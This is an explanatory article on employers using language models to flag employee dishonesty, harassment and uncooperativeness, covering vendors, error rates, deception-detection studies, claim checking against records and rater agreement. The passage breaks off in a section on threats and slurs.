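# Language models as judges of employee honesty and conduct

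## What are employers asking language models to judge?

Employers have long been able to read what their staff write on company systems, but they never had the time to read all of it. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can process every email, chat message and call transcript a company produces and answer questions about each one in ordinary English. Several companies now sell software that uses such models to look for harassment, fraud, rudeness or low morale among employees, and some employers use it. The software is part of a wider market for workplace monitoring, which also covers keystrokes, location and screen activity. That market should pass $4 billion worldwide in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity*.

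### One message, three tasks

Suppose a manager asks a colleague where the quarterly figures are and gets this reply:

> I sent them to finance on Tuesday, like I told you. If they've lost them again, maybe someone else could do the chasing this time.

An employer could ask a model whether the reply breaks a rule. The answer is clearly no if the rule forbids threats, slurs and sexual remarks, but people will disagree if it forbids "disrespectful communication". This is conduct classification, which means deciding whether a message belongs to a defined category of behaviour. Most of the material needed to decide is in the message, the thread around it and the rule.

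The reply also contains a factual claim, that the figures went to finance on Tuesday, which can be checked against the mail server's log. Claim checking means comparing statements in a message with records or other evidence, so a model without access to the log cannot do it here. Even with the log, the comparison only establishes whether the claim is true. If the file went out on Wednesday, the writer may have lied or mixed up the days.

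The manager may really want to know whether this person is evasive or unwilling to help. Inferring a writer's traits or motives from the wording of a message is character judgment. The wording here could equally well come from someone covering for a missed deadline or from an honest employee who did the job on time and is sick of being asked about it. Checking the log or knowing the two people would help a little, but the sentence alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

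Employers can easily drift from one task to another because the same model will produce an answer for each, in equally fluent prose. A company that buys a general-purpose model to find slurs can also use it to rate every employee's candour.

### Counting the errors

A flag is a model's output that marks a message or a person for attention, before anyone has checked whether the output is right. Some flags will be wrong, and the model will miss some messages it should have flagged.

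Suppose a model screens 1,000 messages, 10 of which are abusive, and flags 8 of the abusive messages and 50 of the 990 harmless ones. The base rate, the share of all messages that have the property the employer is looking for, is 1%. The model's sensitivity, the share of abusive messages that it flags, is 80%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless messages that it flags, is about 5%. Although those rates look respectable, only 8 of the 58 flags are correct, so the positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) is about 14%. Vendors can choose which of these figures to quote, and a buyer who hears only one learns little about how well the model performs.

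Every figure of this sort requires ground truth to score the judge against, which for honesty means independent knowledge of whether a statement was honest. A few people reading the same message can come close to establishing whether it contains a slur, but to establish whether it was honest, someone has to know what happened and what the writer believed at the time. An employer seldom knows both.

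A judge of honesty can also have a truth bias, which is a tendency to call statements true whether or not they are, or a lie bias, which is the reverse. If 95 of 100 statements are honest, a judge that calls every statement true is right 95% of the time but catches no lies.

### From inbox to personnel file

A typical system first copies messages from the company's email, Slack, Microsoft Teams or Zoom into an archive and automatically transcribes recorded speech. Smarsh (2026), which archives communications for banks and brokers, advertises that it can capture more than 100 channels, including the prompts that staff type into AI assistants.

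A model then processes each message, and developers build this step in two main ways. One is to train a classifier on many examples labelled, for instance, as harassment or not harassment. The classifier then returns a category or a number for each message. Aware, a startup, sells models built to detect bullying, harassment, discrimination and other behaviour. Its co-founder, Jeff Schumann, told Field in *How Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks are using AI* (CNBC, 2024) that when a client signs up for Aware's analytics tool, the models train on the staff's messages for about two weeks so that the software can tell normal from abnormal at that company.

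The other way is to give a general-purpose language model a prompt, which is a set of written instructions on what to look for. Global Relay, a vendor that sells mainly to financial firms, has former regulators and compliance officers write its prompts, with worked examples. The prompts also direct the model through a series of reasoning steps before it answers. The company says this technique, called chain of thought, improves accuracy.

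The model may output a yes or no, a category, or a score. If it outputs a score, someone has to choose the threshold above which the software raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more real abuse but also flags more innocent people. In a prompted system, the wording of the prompt can set the threshold without a number. For example, "flag any sign of hostility" sets a much lower threshold than "flag clear threats of violence".

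The flag then goes to a person. Global Relay describes queues that route each alert to an analyst with suitable expertise, along with a detailed rationale for the risk the model identified. The rationale saves the analyst time, but it comes from the same model that raised the flag, so it doesn't independently confirm the model's judgment.

The employer's reviewer may then close the alert, open an investigation or pass it to human resources, where it can end up in a personnel record. Aware's clients, for example, can define a policy on violent threats and have the models check Slack and Teams for violations. When the models find one, the software can release the employee's name to a representative the client has designated. Schumann told CNBC that none of Aware's models "make decisions or recommendations regarding employee discipline". That may be true, but the flag still determines whose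 messages an investigator reads. Jutta Williams, co-founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in the same CNBC report that workers who face discipline over a flag can hardly defend themselves without seeing the data behind it.

These products partly replace keyword filters, which follow the same overall process but judge messages much more crudely. Clarke (2025), in *Demystifying AI in surveillance*, a piece for Global Relay, explains that a lexicon-based system flags any message that matches a prescribed list of words, whereas a language model can assess the whole message in context. A lexicon might flag "I could murder a curry" but miss "It would be a pity if your visa paperwork went astray", which may well be a threat. A good model can handle both. Global Relay says its models also decipher attempts at evasion, such as spelling words backwards. Even so, a company representative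 told A-Team Insight that lexicons would stay relevant for years.

Anyone who reads a word list can see exactly what will trigger it, which isn't true of a prompt. But nobody can list the words that only dishonest people use, so a word list for detecting dishonesty was never a serious product, and that used to protect employees. An employer with a language model can now get a verdict on honesty by adding a sentence to the prompt, though how easy the verdict is to get has no bearing on whether it is any good.

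### Which employers use these tools

Vendors name or hint at many customers, but few of those customers confirm it. Aware told CNBC in 2024 that Walmart, Delta Air Lines, T-Mobile, Chevron, Starbucks, Nestlé and AstraZeneca all used its technology. Delta said that it used Aware to follow trends and sentiment as feedback, and to keep legal records from its internal social platform. AstraZeneca said that it used the search and investigation product, eDiscovery, but did not use analytics to monitor sentiment or toxicity. The other five did not reply to CNBC.

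Aware's eDiscovery tool can flag individuals by name, but its analytics tool, according to Schumann, cannot. The analytics tool reports on groups; his example was workers over 40 in one part of the United States reacting badly to a policy. An employer that "uses Aware" might therefore be getting a mood chart or a report to HR that names someone, and only the employer can say which.

The email-security company Mimecast bought Aware on 14 August 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mimecast acquires Aware to enhance security and compliance in workplace collaboration tools* (2024), and promised to keep supporting Aware's existing customers. A Mimecast datasheet (2024), still in a UK government purchasing catalogue in January 2026, offers "Aware Search & Discover", with filters for positive or negative sentiment and for offensive or hateful speech. Mimecast also claims that investigators can "instantly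 understand intent" by viewing whole conversations, including edits and deletions. The product is therefore still on sale, but CNBC's customer list is too old to show who uses it now.

Most of the public information about the newer tools built on language models is advertising. In May 2026, Smarsh announced a "Misconduct Detection Agent", then in beta testing, to pick up subtle signs of market manipulation, insider activity, harassment and "secrecy". It is unclear from the announcement whether the agent looks for definable secretive conduct, such as moving a conversation to a private phone, or for secretiveness as a trait. Smarsh claims 18 of the top 20 North American, European and Asian banks as clients across its whole product range, but it names no user of the agent. A second product, described in Smarsh's *Agentic AI That Surfaces Non-Financial Risks Early*, covers bullying, retaliation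 and undisclosed conflicts of interest across messages and HR cases.

Smarsh advertises a 60% cut in false positives and three to five times more risks identified. These claims are hard to use because the announcement doesn't give the original false-positive rate, the new one, or the sensitivity. In *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?* (Dunham, 2026), Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers University, sensibly advises employers to press vendors for their false-positive and false-negative rates, ideally with outside verification.

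Burger King is a better-documented example because the company itself has described what it is doing. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) reports a trial in 500 US restaurants of a voice assistant called Patty. It helps staff with recipes and stock, and it can also record when they say "welcome", "please" and "thank you" and share that with managers. The company says that this is for coaching and is "not about scoring individuals". It told Deseret News (2026) that Patty runs only while a customer is at the drive-through. Although a language model powers the assistant, the courtesy measure is a word count, much like an old keyword filter. That may change. According to The Shortcut's *Burger King has launched a war on manners*, managers can already ask how friendly their location is, and the company is working on capturing tone of voice.

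Co-op Legal Services, a British law firm that belongs to the Co-op retail group, confirms that it uses AI to review all customer conversations, as Rose (2026) reported in *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls*. A whistleblower told *The Guardian* that an OpenAI system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call about wills, probate and estates, and that managers receive pass and fail scores that they use to analyse performance. The firm says that reviewing every call makes service more consistent and coaching better informed, and helps keep "empathy" central to the work. It had received no formal complaints about the system. Checking whether a call covered the fees is conduct classification, but assessing whether the adviser showed empathy is close to a character judgment unless the firm has specified what an empathetic call contains.

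Such scoring is common in British call centres. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025. They found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis (software that estimates how positive or negative a conversation is). Union representatives told them that sentiment-related measures could change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. Managers and software developers usually assure staff that only the technical content of a call counts, but many of the representatives doubted this.

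Twenty-six Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and then used the scores to choose whom to lay off in 2026. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case, according to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). The alleged scoring concerned output rather than honesty.

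### Has any employer scored honesty itself?

No well-documented case has surfaced of an employer using a language model to score staff on honesty or cooperativeness as such. This is only weak evidence that none do, since an employer would have little reason to announce it. The closest cases come from government and Amazon.

In April 2025, Trump appointees at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told managers that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, was using AI to scan staff communications for language hostile to Trump or Musk, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say*. The appointees also said the team would be looking for people whose work did not align with the administration's mission. A third person described the search for hostile language. Reuters could not confirm that the system was in use. The EPA said it was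 looking at AI for administrative efficiency and was not using it to make personnel decisions with DOGE, but it did not directly address the question of surveillance. If the account is right, DOGE was using AI to judge employees' political loyalty from their wording.

The campaign group PEER (2026) filed records requests with the agency on 5 March 2026. According to the National Law Review, the requests include any AI-generated reports scoring employees on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment", though this does not show that such reports exist.

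In 2025, federal workers received an email asking them to list what they had done in the past week. Three sources told NBC Bay Area that the answers would go into a language model, which would determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The model would be judging the job more than the worker, but its judgment would depend on how well the worker described the job.

*Amazon uses AI to monitor union risk in UK warehouses* (Breese, 2026) describes Atlas, Amazon's in-house AI forecasting tool, based on internal documents made public through a court fight with a Canadian union. Atlas gives each warehouse a score from 100 to 900, where a low score means a high risk of unionising, sit-ins or similar action. Its inputs include Reddit posts and employees' answers to internal surveys. Sixteen sites in the United States, Canada and Britain were in the top risk tier. Amazon says that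 Atlas works only at the level of a building and does not track individuals' opinions or union membership. Breese does not identify Atlas as a language model, and by Amazon's description it does not judge individuals. The case still shows that Amazon is interested in predicting who will be uncooperative and has data on the subject.

### Why employers want this

The best argument for these tools is that they read everything, so they can detect harassment that nobody reports. A hotline works only if someone calls it, and the person with most to report may depend on the offender for shifts, promotion and references. SHRM's *Predicting Misconduct*, from the US association for HR professionals, describes employers moving from telephone hotlines to reporting apps and then adding machine learning. To pointed out to Dunham that the software can follow a manager's digital behaviour across years and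 many subordinates, including messages that no other colleague sees. He also said that it misses anything said in person, and any history between two people that makes a harsh line a joke. He would use the output to decide what a human looks at first.

Some employers hesitate for the less noble reason that a company has to act once it has found harassment. The employment lawyer Tracy Billows told Bloomberg that she advises clients, "Don't open a door you're not prepared to walk through" (Seyfarth, *Bloomberg Quotes Tracy Billows on AI Workplace Monitoring Tools*, 2026).

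Fraud and theft by insiders are another motive. Mimecast's *42% of Organizations Report Rise in Malicious Insider Threats Over Past Year* (2026) reports a survey of 2,500 IT and security decision makers, in which the share of organisations reporting an increase in malicious insider incidents rose to 42%, from 33% in 2024. Mimecast sells protection against these threats, and the figure measures how many organisations perceive a rise, not how many incidents occurred. Still, insider fraud and theft are real problems, and a fraudster's messages are an obvious place to look for evidence.

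Financial firms have less choice about monitoring communications. In the United States, Rule 3110 of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires firms to have procedures for reviewing correspondence and internal messages that concern their investment banking or securities business. British and EU rules require investment firms to record calls and electronic messages about client orders. Regulators worldwide have imposed more than $4 billion in fines in recent years for failures of record-keeping and supervision, according to Thomson Reuters. Human reviewers at a large bank can read only a small fraction of its communications, and keyword lists produce too many false alarms, so banks have good reason to want a better filter.

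The duty covers less than the software does, though. Global Relay says its customers need to detect insider trading, market manipulation, conflicts of interest, corruption and bribery. These are types of conduct, and investigators can often check a suspicion against trading records. Global Relay also says regulators expect firms to be able to explain why they flagged something. Rule 3110 does not require firms to judge whether a trader is an honest person.

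### Earlier honesty tests at work

Employers wanted an opinion on their employees' honesty long before they could scan messages. In 1921 John Larson, a police officer in Berkeley, California, built a machine that recorded blood pressure and breathing while a suspect answered questions. Leonarde Keeler, who had worked with Larson, refined it and in the 1930s sold his services to Chicago banks and shops that suspected their staff of stealing. The polygraph records bodily arousal, from which the examiner infers lying. An honest but frightened clerk can produce much the same trace as a guilty one. Examiners often cited confessions as proof that the method worked, but this evidence left out honest people who had failed the test and had nothing to confess. American companies kept using the polygraph on job applicants as well as suspects until 1988, when Congress barred most private employers from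 doing so.

Written integrity tests were already on the market by then, and they filled much of the gap. John Reid, another Chicago polygraph examiner, developed one of the first around the middle of the century. An overt integrity test asks applicants how common they think theft is, how severely an employer should punish it and what they have taken themselves, on the theory that people who steal regard stealing as normal. Other versions ask indirectly, through personality questions about reliability or thrill-seeking. Researchers have mostly checked these tests against later theft, disciplinary trouble or absence. A test can do passably by that standard, sorting a large group of applicants into better and worse risks, and still be wrong about many of the individuals.

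People who took a polygraph or filled out a questionnaire knew they were being tested, but a language model can judge an employee's honesty from messages the employee wrote to a colleague years earlier about something else.

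## Can a language model tell honest messages from dishonest ones?

Most people are bad at telling whether someone is lying. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled decades of experiments in which volunteers judged other people's statements. The volunteers were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to assume that others are honest. Police officers and other professionals do little better, though many are confident that they can spot a liar.

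In published tests on the same task, software was between 16% and 92% accurate, depending on the method, the instructions and, above all, the kind of statement it had to judge.

### Why wording is weak evidence

Psychologists have suggested many verbal signs of lying. Liars supposedly give fewer details, avoid details that anyone could check, and contradict themselves because inventing a story takes effort. Several of these signs exist on average, but they are weak. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of research on detecting lies in text by computer and collects earlier estimates of how accurately individual signs identify lies. Software that counts types of words is about 55% accurate when it uses one sign at a time. Counting the details that someone could check is about 60% accurate. Combining many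 signs could in theory reach 68%.

Liars seldom have to invent everything. Someone who missed a deadline can describe a real week at work and change only the day they finished. Others borrow real details from something that happened to them on another occasion. Honest people, meanwhile, forget things, hedge ("I'm fairly sure I sent it, probably Tuesday") and leave out whatever they think the reader already knows.

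Work messages are also hard to judge because many are only a line or two long, and the writer can revise them before sending, which removes any false starts. An interviewer who suspects a lie can ask questions that make lying more demanding, but a model scanning past email cannot. Loconte and colleagues cite one estimate that such questioning raises accuracy from 56% in standard interviews to 71%.

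### What trained classifiers achieve

Most of the research concerns classifiers trained on statements labelled as truthful or deceptive. Researchers convert the text into numbers, such as word counts, fit a statistical model that separates the two groups, and usually test it on statements left out of the training data.

Loconte and colleagues found 289 reports of such work, published up to the end of 2025 and describing 6,136 models. They could pool the results of 3,653 models, tested on 97 datasets. The average accuracy was 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%) for test sets in which half the statements are true, where guessing would get 50%. If the errors fell equally on honest and deceptive statements, a classifier this accurate would call about 26 of every 100 honest statements deceptive. In a workplace where most messages are honest, it would wrongly flag many of them.

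Trained people who score statements by hand, using checklists of the same signs, reach about 70% accuracy. Loconte and colleagues therefore suspect that accuracy from words alone can't exceed 70% to 75%. They argue that software is still the best option, since unaided human judgment is much worse and scoring by hand is slow. That is a good argument for using software over a manager's hunches, but software can produce a verdict on everyone, not just the few people a manager has hunches about.

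The 74.4% also rests on doubtful labels. Only 36 of the 289 reports (12.46%) used a clear ground truth that anyone could verify. In such studies, participants might describe a video that the researchers can also watch, or take part in a staged crime. In another 38% of reports, researchers told some participants to lie and others to be truthful, but had little control over what they wrote. People who try to be truthful can include false details without noticing, and people told to lie may describe something that really happened to them.

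About a quarter of the reports inferred whether a statement was honest from evidence such as a court verdict or the opinions of people who read it. Readers' opinions are a poor way to test whether software can spot lies if people can barely spot them.

Weak labels can raise or lower measured accuracy. Studies that relied on instructions to lie reported accuracy 5.7 percentage points higher than studies with verifiable ground truth, while studies that inferred the truth from plausible substitutes, such as verdicts, reported accuracy 5.2 points lower.

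The statements come from a narrow range. Fake reviews were the subject of 42% of the reports, and 26% used the same collections of hotel reviews, which the computer scientist Myle Ott and colleagues released from 2011 onwards. The genuine reviews came mostly from TripAdvisor, and the researchers paid people online to write the fake ones. A classifier can score well on these reviews by learning differences between holidaymakers and paid writers that have little to do with lying.

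Researchers tested only 24% of the models on a separate dataset. Accuracy in those tests was 4.7 points lower on average, and in some studies it fell to chance when the subject matter changed. For example, a classifier trained to spot deceptive opinions failed on deceptive statements about what someone intended to do. An employer makes the same kind of change when it buys a classifier trained on reviews or testimony and runs it on Slack messages.

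More advanced technology has made little difference. Models such as BERT, an earlier kind of language model that researchers retrain for a single task, beat simple statistical methods by 3.5 points. Large language models, which researchers mostly used with only a prompt, did 1.2 points worse than the simple methods. That comparison comes from only 12 reports, so it doesn't settle how good large language models are.

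### What a model does with only a prompt

When an employer adds "flag anyone who is being dishonest" to a prompt, the model has to judge each message from its general knowledge and the wording of the instructions, without the benefit of training on labelled lies. Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested language models in roughly this situation in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*.

Markowitz and Levine took 700 statements from five published datasets: hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony, and two sets of interviews with students who denied cheating in a trivia game. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash each judged every statement. The instructions summarised one of seven theories of lying. In half the runs, the software also searched the theory's main publications and gave the model the six most relevant passages, a technique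 called retrieval-augmented generation. They compare this to letting a student take a cheat sheet into an exam.

Four language models each judged 700 statements under seven theories, with and without the passages, and 54.6% of the 39,200 judgments were correct. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the passages and 54.6% without them. Human volunteers do about as well. Always answering "true" would have scored 59.4%, because 416 of the statements were true.

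The choice of theory did have a large effect on how often the models accused people. The table shows results for each theory, with both conditions combined.

| Theory in the instructions | Its main idea | Judged true | Lies caught | Honest statements called lies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that someone could check | 32.2% | 78.3% | 60.6% | 55.2% |
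| Details and complications | Honest accounts are richer and messier | 46.9% | 64.6% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| Leakage | Hidden emotions show in behaviour | 55.7% | 46.9% | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| Four-factor theory | Lying brings arousal, emotion, effort and self-control | 58.3% | 43.8% | 40.3% | 53.2% |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Liars adapt to the listener | 58.9% | 40.1% | 41.7% | 50.9% |
| Information manipulation theory | Liars omit, distort or obscure information | 68.2% | 31.0% | 32.4% | 52.7% |
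| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and believing them is normal | 88.1% | 12.8% | 11.3% | 57.9% |

Accuracy varied by about 8 percentage points from one theory to another, but the share of statements judged true varied by 56 points. The verifiability approach produced a strong lie bias. Models using it caught most of the lies, but only by also calling six in ten honest statements lies. Truth-default theory produced a strong truth bias, and models using it accused hardly anyone, whether or not they were lying. Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gave the models a rule for answering when the text didn't settle the question, but did not help them find more evidence in the text.

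That is mostly right, but the accuracy column obscures a difference between the theories. Under the two theories about detail, the models labeled lies as lies 18 or 19 percentage points more often than they labeled honest statements as lies. Under the other five, the gap was less than 5 points, and for two of them it was slightly negative. Looking at detail therefore helped somewhat, mostly with the hotel reviews. The paid reviewers had never needed to stay at the hotel, whereas people lying about whether they like a friend still have a real friend to describe. When the instructions described details and complications, without the extra passages, the models judged 70.6% of the reviews correctly but only 51.7% of the opinions about friends.

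Levine developed truth-default theory, one of the seven theories, but, according to the paper, took no part in building the systems or calculating the results. In any case, the results don't show that the theory can detect lies, since its 57.9% accuracy reflects how many of the statements were true.

### How instructions and setting change the verdict

A much smaller change to a prompt can have an effect similar to adding the theories. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models the same 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, with three prompts. One prompt asked whether the writer was "lying or telling the truth". Another warned that the text "might be deceptive or truthful" and asked which it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5% of the reviews true with the neutral wording and 29% with the warning. Its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%.

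An employer could make the same sort of change by accident. If a compliance officer rewrites a prompt to sound more serious, the model may flag twice as many people as dishonest, while the vendor still advertises the same accuracy.

Barkett and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, judge honesty better than models that answer directly. On average, the three reasoning models in the main comparison judged 59% of the reviews true, while their three non-reasoning counterparts judged 71% true. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had the best single result. It got 74.5% right with the warning prompt and did about equally well on genuine and fake reviews. OpenAI's non-reasoning model GPT-4.1 got 55% right with that prompt because it judged 93% of the reviews true.

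Reasoning didn't help consistently, though. OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model released alongside o3, caught only 7% of the fake reviews with the neutral prompt. With the same prompt, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 judged 92.5% of the reviews true and was right 52.5% of the time. The reviews had been online for years and were probably in the models' training data, which could have affected the results. The researchers believe it had no measurable effect, but they didn't test this.

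The same model can also lean towards believing people in one setting and disbelieving them in another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 experiments in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. When the speakers talked about their friends, the model judged 71.7% of the statements true and was right 57.7% of the time, its best result. When it judged interrogations about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of the interviewees liars. In one experiment, it recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths, according to the Michigan State University article *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025).

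The model was least accurate on interviews where human judges score over 70%. With a realistic mix of interviewees, most of them honest, it got 15.9% right, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. A judge that calls nearly everyone a liar would score this badly when most people are honest, so the low score doesn't mean that the model had learned to recognise lies and then reported the reverse.

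This result matters for employers because an investigation is much more like the cheating interrogation than like a chat about friends. Companies most want a model to judge messages in which someone has to explain themselves, and an accusatory question may by itself make some models more likely to answer "lying". Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, and a newer one might not react in the same way, but a vendor's test on everyday messages wouldn't show whether it does.

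### The high score on court transcripts

The strongest evidence for prompted models comes from *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025), which tested GPT-4o and two smaller models, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, on three of the same sources. GPT-4o reached 79.6% on transcripts of 121 video clips from court cases, which is above the average for trained classifiers and far above what human volunteers usually manage.

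Before GPT-4o judged each clip, the researchers showed it up to ten similar clips with the correct answers. Without any examples, it scored 67.6%. Some witnesses appear in more than one clip, so the model could have been shown the answer for another statement by the person it was judging. An employer has no comparable set of messages from its own staff already labeled honest or dishonest.

The labels are a larger problem. Clips were labelled deceptive if the defendant was found guilty, and truthful if the defendant was acquitted or exonerated. Courts sometimes reach the wrong verdict, and a guilty defendant may say many true things on the stand. In one clip labelled deceptive, someone says how sorry they are to what sounds like a grieving family, and it is unclear what the lie would be. A model that agrees with these labels 80% of the time is partly predicting who was convicted.

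GPT-4o reached only 55.7% on the opinions about friends, even with well-chosen examples. The researchers who recorded the videos of these opinions had told people when to lie.

Miah and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. This didn't reliably improve accuracy, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on the court clips when it had to give reasons. The explanations show which signs the models rely on, and these are largely the ones from psychology textbooks. In the friends dataset, Llama 3.1 cited vagueness in 16 of its judgments and called the speaker deceptive every time, but 11 of the 16 were telling the truth. One of the truthful speakers said the group had stopped seeing a former friend for "that whole reason" without spelling out the reason, as people do in ordinary conversation. In another explanation, a model treated "the best person in the world" as suspicious exaggeration,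 but the speaker really was that fond of her friend.

Commercial systems such as Global Relay's attach a written rationale to each alert for the analyst who reviews it. A rationale like those above would sound sensible and cite the employee's own words, and the analyst could not tell from it that the employee was honest.

### Why 74% and 55% can both be right

The pooled average of 74.4% and the 54.6% for prompted models are compatible because they measure different things. Most of the classifiers in the pooled average were trained on hundreds of labelled statements of the same kind as those in the test. Markowitz and Levine gave their models no labelled examples in the instructions and had them judge five quite different kinds of statement, including the cheating interviews, in which most of the students were honest.

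Miah and colleagues tried both approaches on the same statements, so their results separate the effect of training from that of the data. Their trained classifier was RoBERTa, a small model related to BERT.

| Statements | Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, best result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court clips | 76.3% | 67.6% | 79.6% |
| Opinions about friends | 67.9% | 52.4% | 55.7% |
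| Hotel reviews | 88.1% | 58.5% | 74.5% |
| Phone reviews | 73.2% | 64.2% | 64.4% |

Training raised scores by 9 to 30 points compared with a prompt with no examples. This is far more than the 1.2-point gap in the meta-analysis, which averages over different studies and includes prompts with examples. The largest gain was on the hotel reviews, where a classifier can learn to tell the two groups of writers apart. The gain was only 9 points on the phone reviews, which avoid this flaw because every reviewer owned the phone and came from the same online panel. After training, Llama 3.1 scored 92% on the hotel reviews, the highest figure in any of these tests, and 73% on the phone reviews.

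An employer using a general-purpose model with a prompt should therefore expect accuracy nearer 55% than 74%, unless tests on its own messages show otherwise. The experiments with prompted models used reviews, testimony, interviews and remarks about friends, none of which is much like a reply to a manager about a late report. To measure accuracy on work messages, someone would have to collect real ones and establish independently which were lies, and employers find that hard to do.

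The tests also leave out the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models they include are Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Newer models may well do better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the four in the 2026 experiment, and the gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 on identical reviews shows that the choice of model can matter a great deal. A stronger model might notice a contradiction between two long emails that a weaker one would miss. But if an honest person and a liar would both have written "I sent it on Tuesday", no model can tell them apart from the text alone.

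### Checking claims against records

The verifiability approach counts the details in a statement that someone could check. An employer can often check them, because it holds the mail logs, calendars, door records, invoices and earlier messages. Markowitz and Levine name evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, but their experiments gave the models neither, only the words.

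Suppose an engineer writes to a manager, "All twelve units passed the safety test before they shipped." A model asked whether the engineer sounds honest has only those ten words to judge from. If it has access to the company's systems, it can instead check each claim in the sentence: twelve units shipped, all were tested, all passed, and the tests came before shipping. It can find the shipping note and the test rig's log, compare their dates and serial numbers, and return the relevant entries. If the log shows tests on only nine units, a reviewer can confirm that by reading the log.

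The strength of this method is that the log does not depend on how the engineer writes, so a blunt or nervous person gets the same result as a charming one. The engineer can also answer a concern based on the log, for instance by producing the results for the other three units, whereas a claim that their email sounded evasive is hard to answer.

Language models are useful here because the work is tedious. A person might need a day to trace a disputed expense claim through receipts, calendars and several email threads, while a model can assemble the same material in minutes. But the model may misread an ambiguous sentence, match the wrong serial number, or treat a missing record as proof that nothing happened. The employer should therefore require it to include the record with its conclusion, and to answer "no record found" when it finds none. The records can also be wrong, for example because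 a clock was set to another time zone or a rig failed to save a result.

Many statements can't be checked against a record. If an employee writes "I've been finding it hard to work with the new team", the mail server's records can't show whether that is sincere. Checking each sentence also misses some kinds of deception. Information manipulation theory predicts that the most common way to deceive is to leave something out. If the engineer had written "nine units passed" and not mentioned the other three, every word would have been true. A model could catch that only if someone asked it what the records contain that the message omits, and even then the engineer may have had an innocent reason to leave it out.

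A mismatch with the records shows that a statement was false, but people often say false things in good faith. Loconte and colleagues adopt a definition of deception in which a person deliberately tries to convince someone of what "the liar knows to be false". Proving deception therefore also requires proving knowledge and intent, and the test log records neither. The engineer may have relied on a colleague who said that the tests were finished, or confused this batch with the previous one. Three units may have gone through a different rig.

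Other records can sometimes help. If the engineer had written to a colleague the evening before, "We'll have to skip the last three," an honest mistake would be much harder to believe. A model can search for such a message, and it would be better evidence than any analysis of the engineer's tone. But the colleague might have replied by phone that there was time for the last three, so someone has to ask the engineer what happened before the company accuses the engineer of lying.

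## Can it recognise uncooperative or abusive conduct?

Abuse is easier to recognise than lying because it is often evident from the words alone. Uncooperative conduct is much harder to recognise because it depends on what the person had been asked to do and whether they had a good reason to refuse. Harassment, rudeness, passive aggression and evasiveness fall somewhere between the two. Language models recognise explicit abuse fairly well. Their performance on the vaguer categories is hard to measure because people who read the same message disagree about it.

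### Measuring whether people agree

Suppose two managers read the same 100 messages and mark the ones they find uncooperative.

| | Manager B: uncooperative | Manager B: fine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A: uncooperative | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Manager A: fine | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 messages, which sounds impressive. But if each had picked 10 messages by lottery, they would both have picked a given message 1% of the time (10% × 10%) and both passed over it 81% of the time (90% × 90%). Luck alone would therefore produce 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get from luck towards perfect agreement:

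κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. Under the convention in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial, and researchers typically want more than 0.67 before they draw conclusions. The two managers' kappa is well below that. Of the 15 messages that at least one of them objected to, both objected to only 5.

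Suppose a model copies Manager A's marks exactly. Manager A would call it perfect, but Manager B would find that it caught only half of the uncooperative messages and that half of its flags were wrong. Without an independent reason to trust one manager over the other, nobody can tell which score is right. A majority vote among many raters gives a more stable label, but matching it only shows that the model can predict what most raters dislike.

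Kappa can also understate agreement when one answer is very common. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked annotations that were nearly all correct. They agreed 92.6% of the time, yet their kappa was 0.067. A low kappa for a rare kind of message is therefore a reason to look at the disagreements themselves.

Researchers often leave out material on which people disagree. *Combating Toxic Language* (2025), a review of research on abuse among software developers, required studies that used human labels to have a kappa (a measure of agreement between labellers) of at least 0.6. That is sensible quality control, but it makes accuracy figures from such studies weak evidence of how well models recognise vaguer kinds of conduct.

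### Threats, slurs and personal attacks

The correct answer depends on whether the message contains what the rule forbids. Readers mostly agree on whether it does, though a few cases are awkward, such as an employee quoting a slur to report it.

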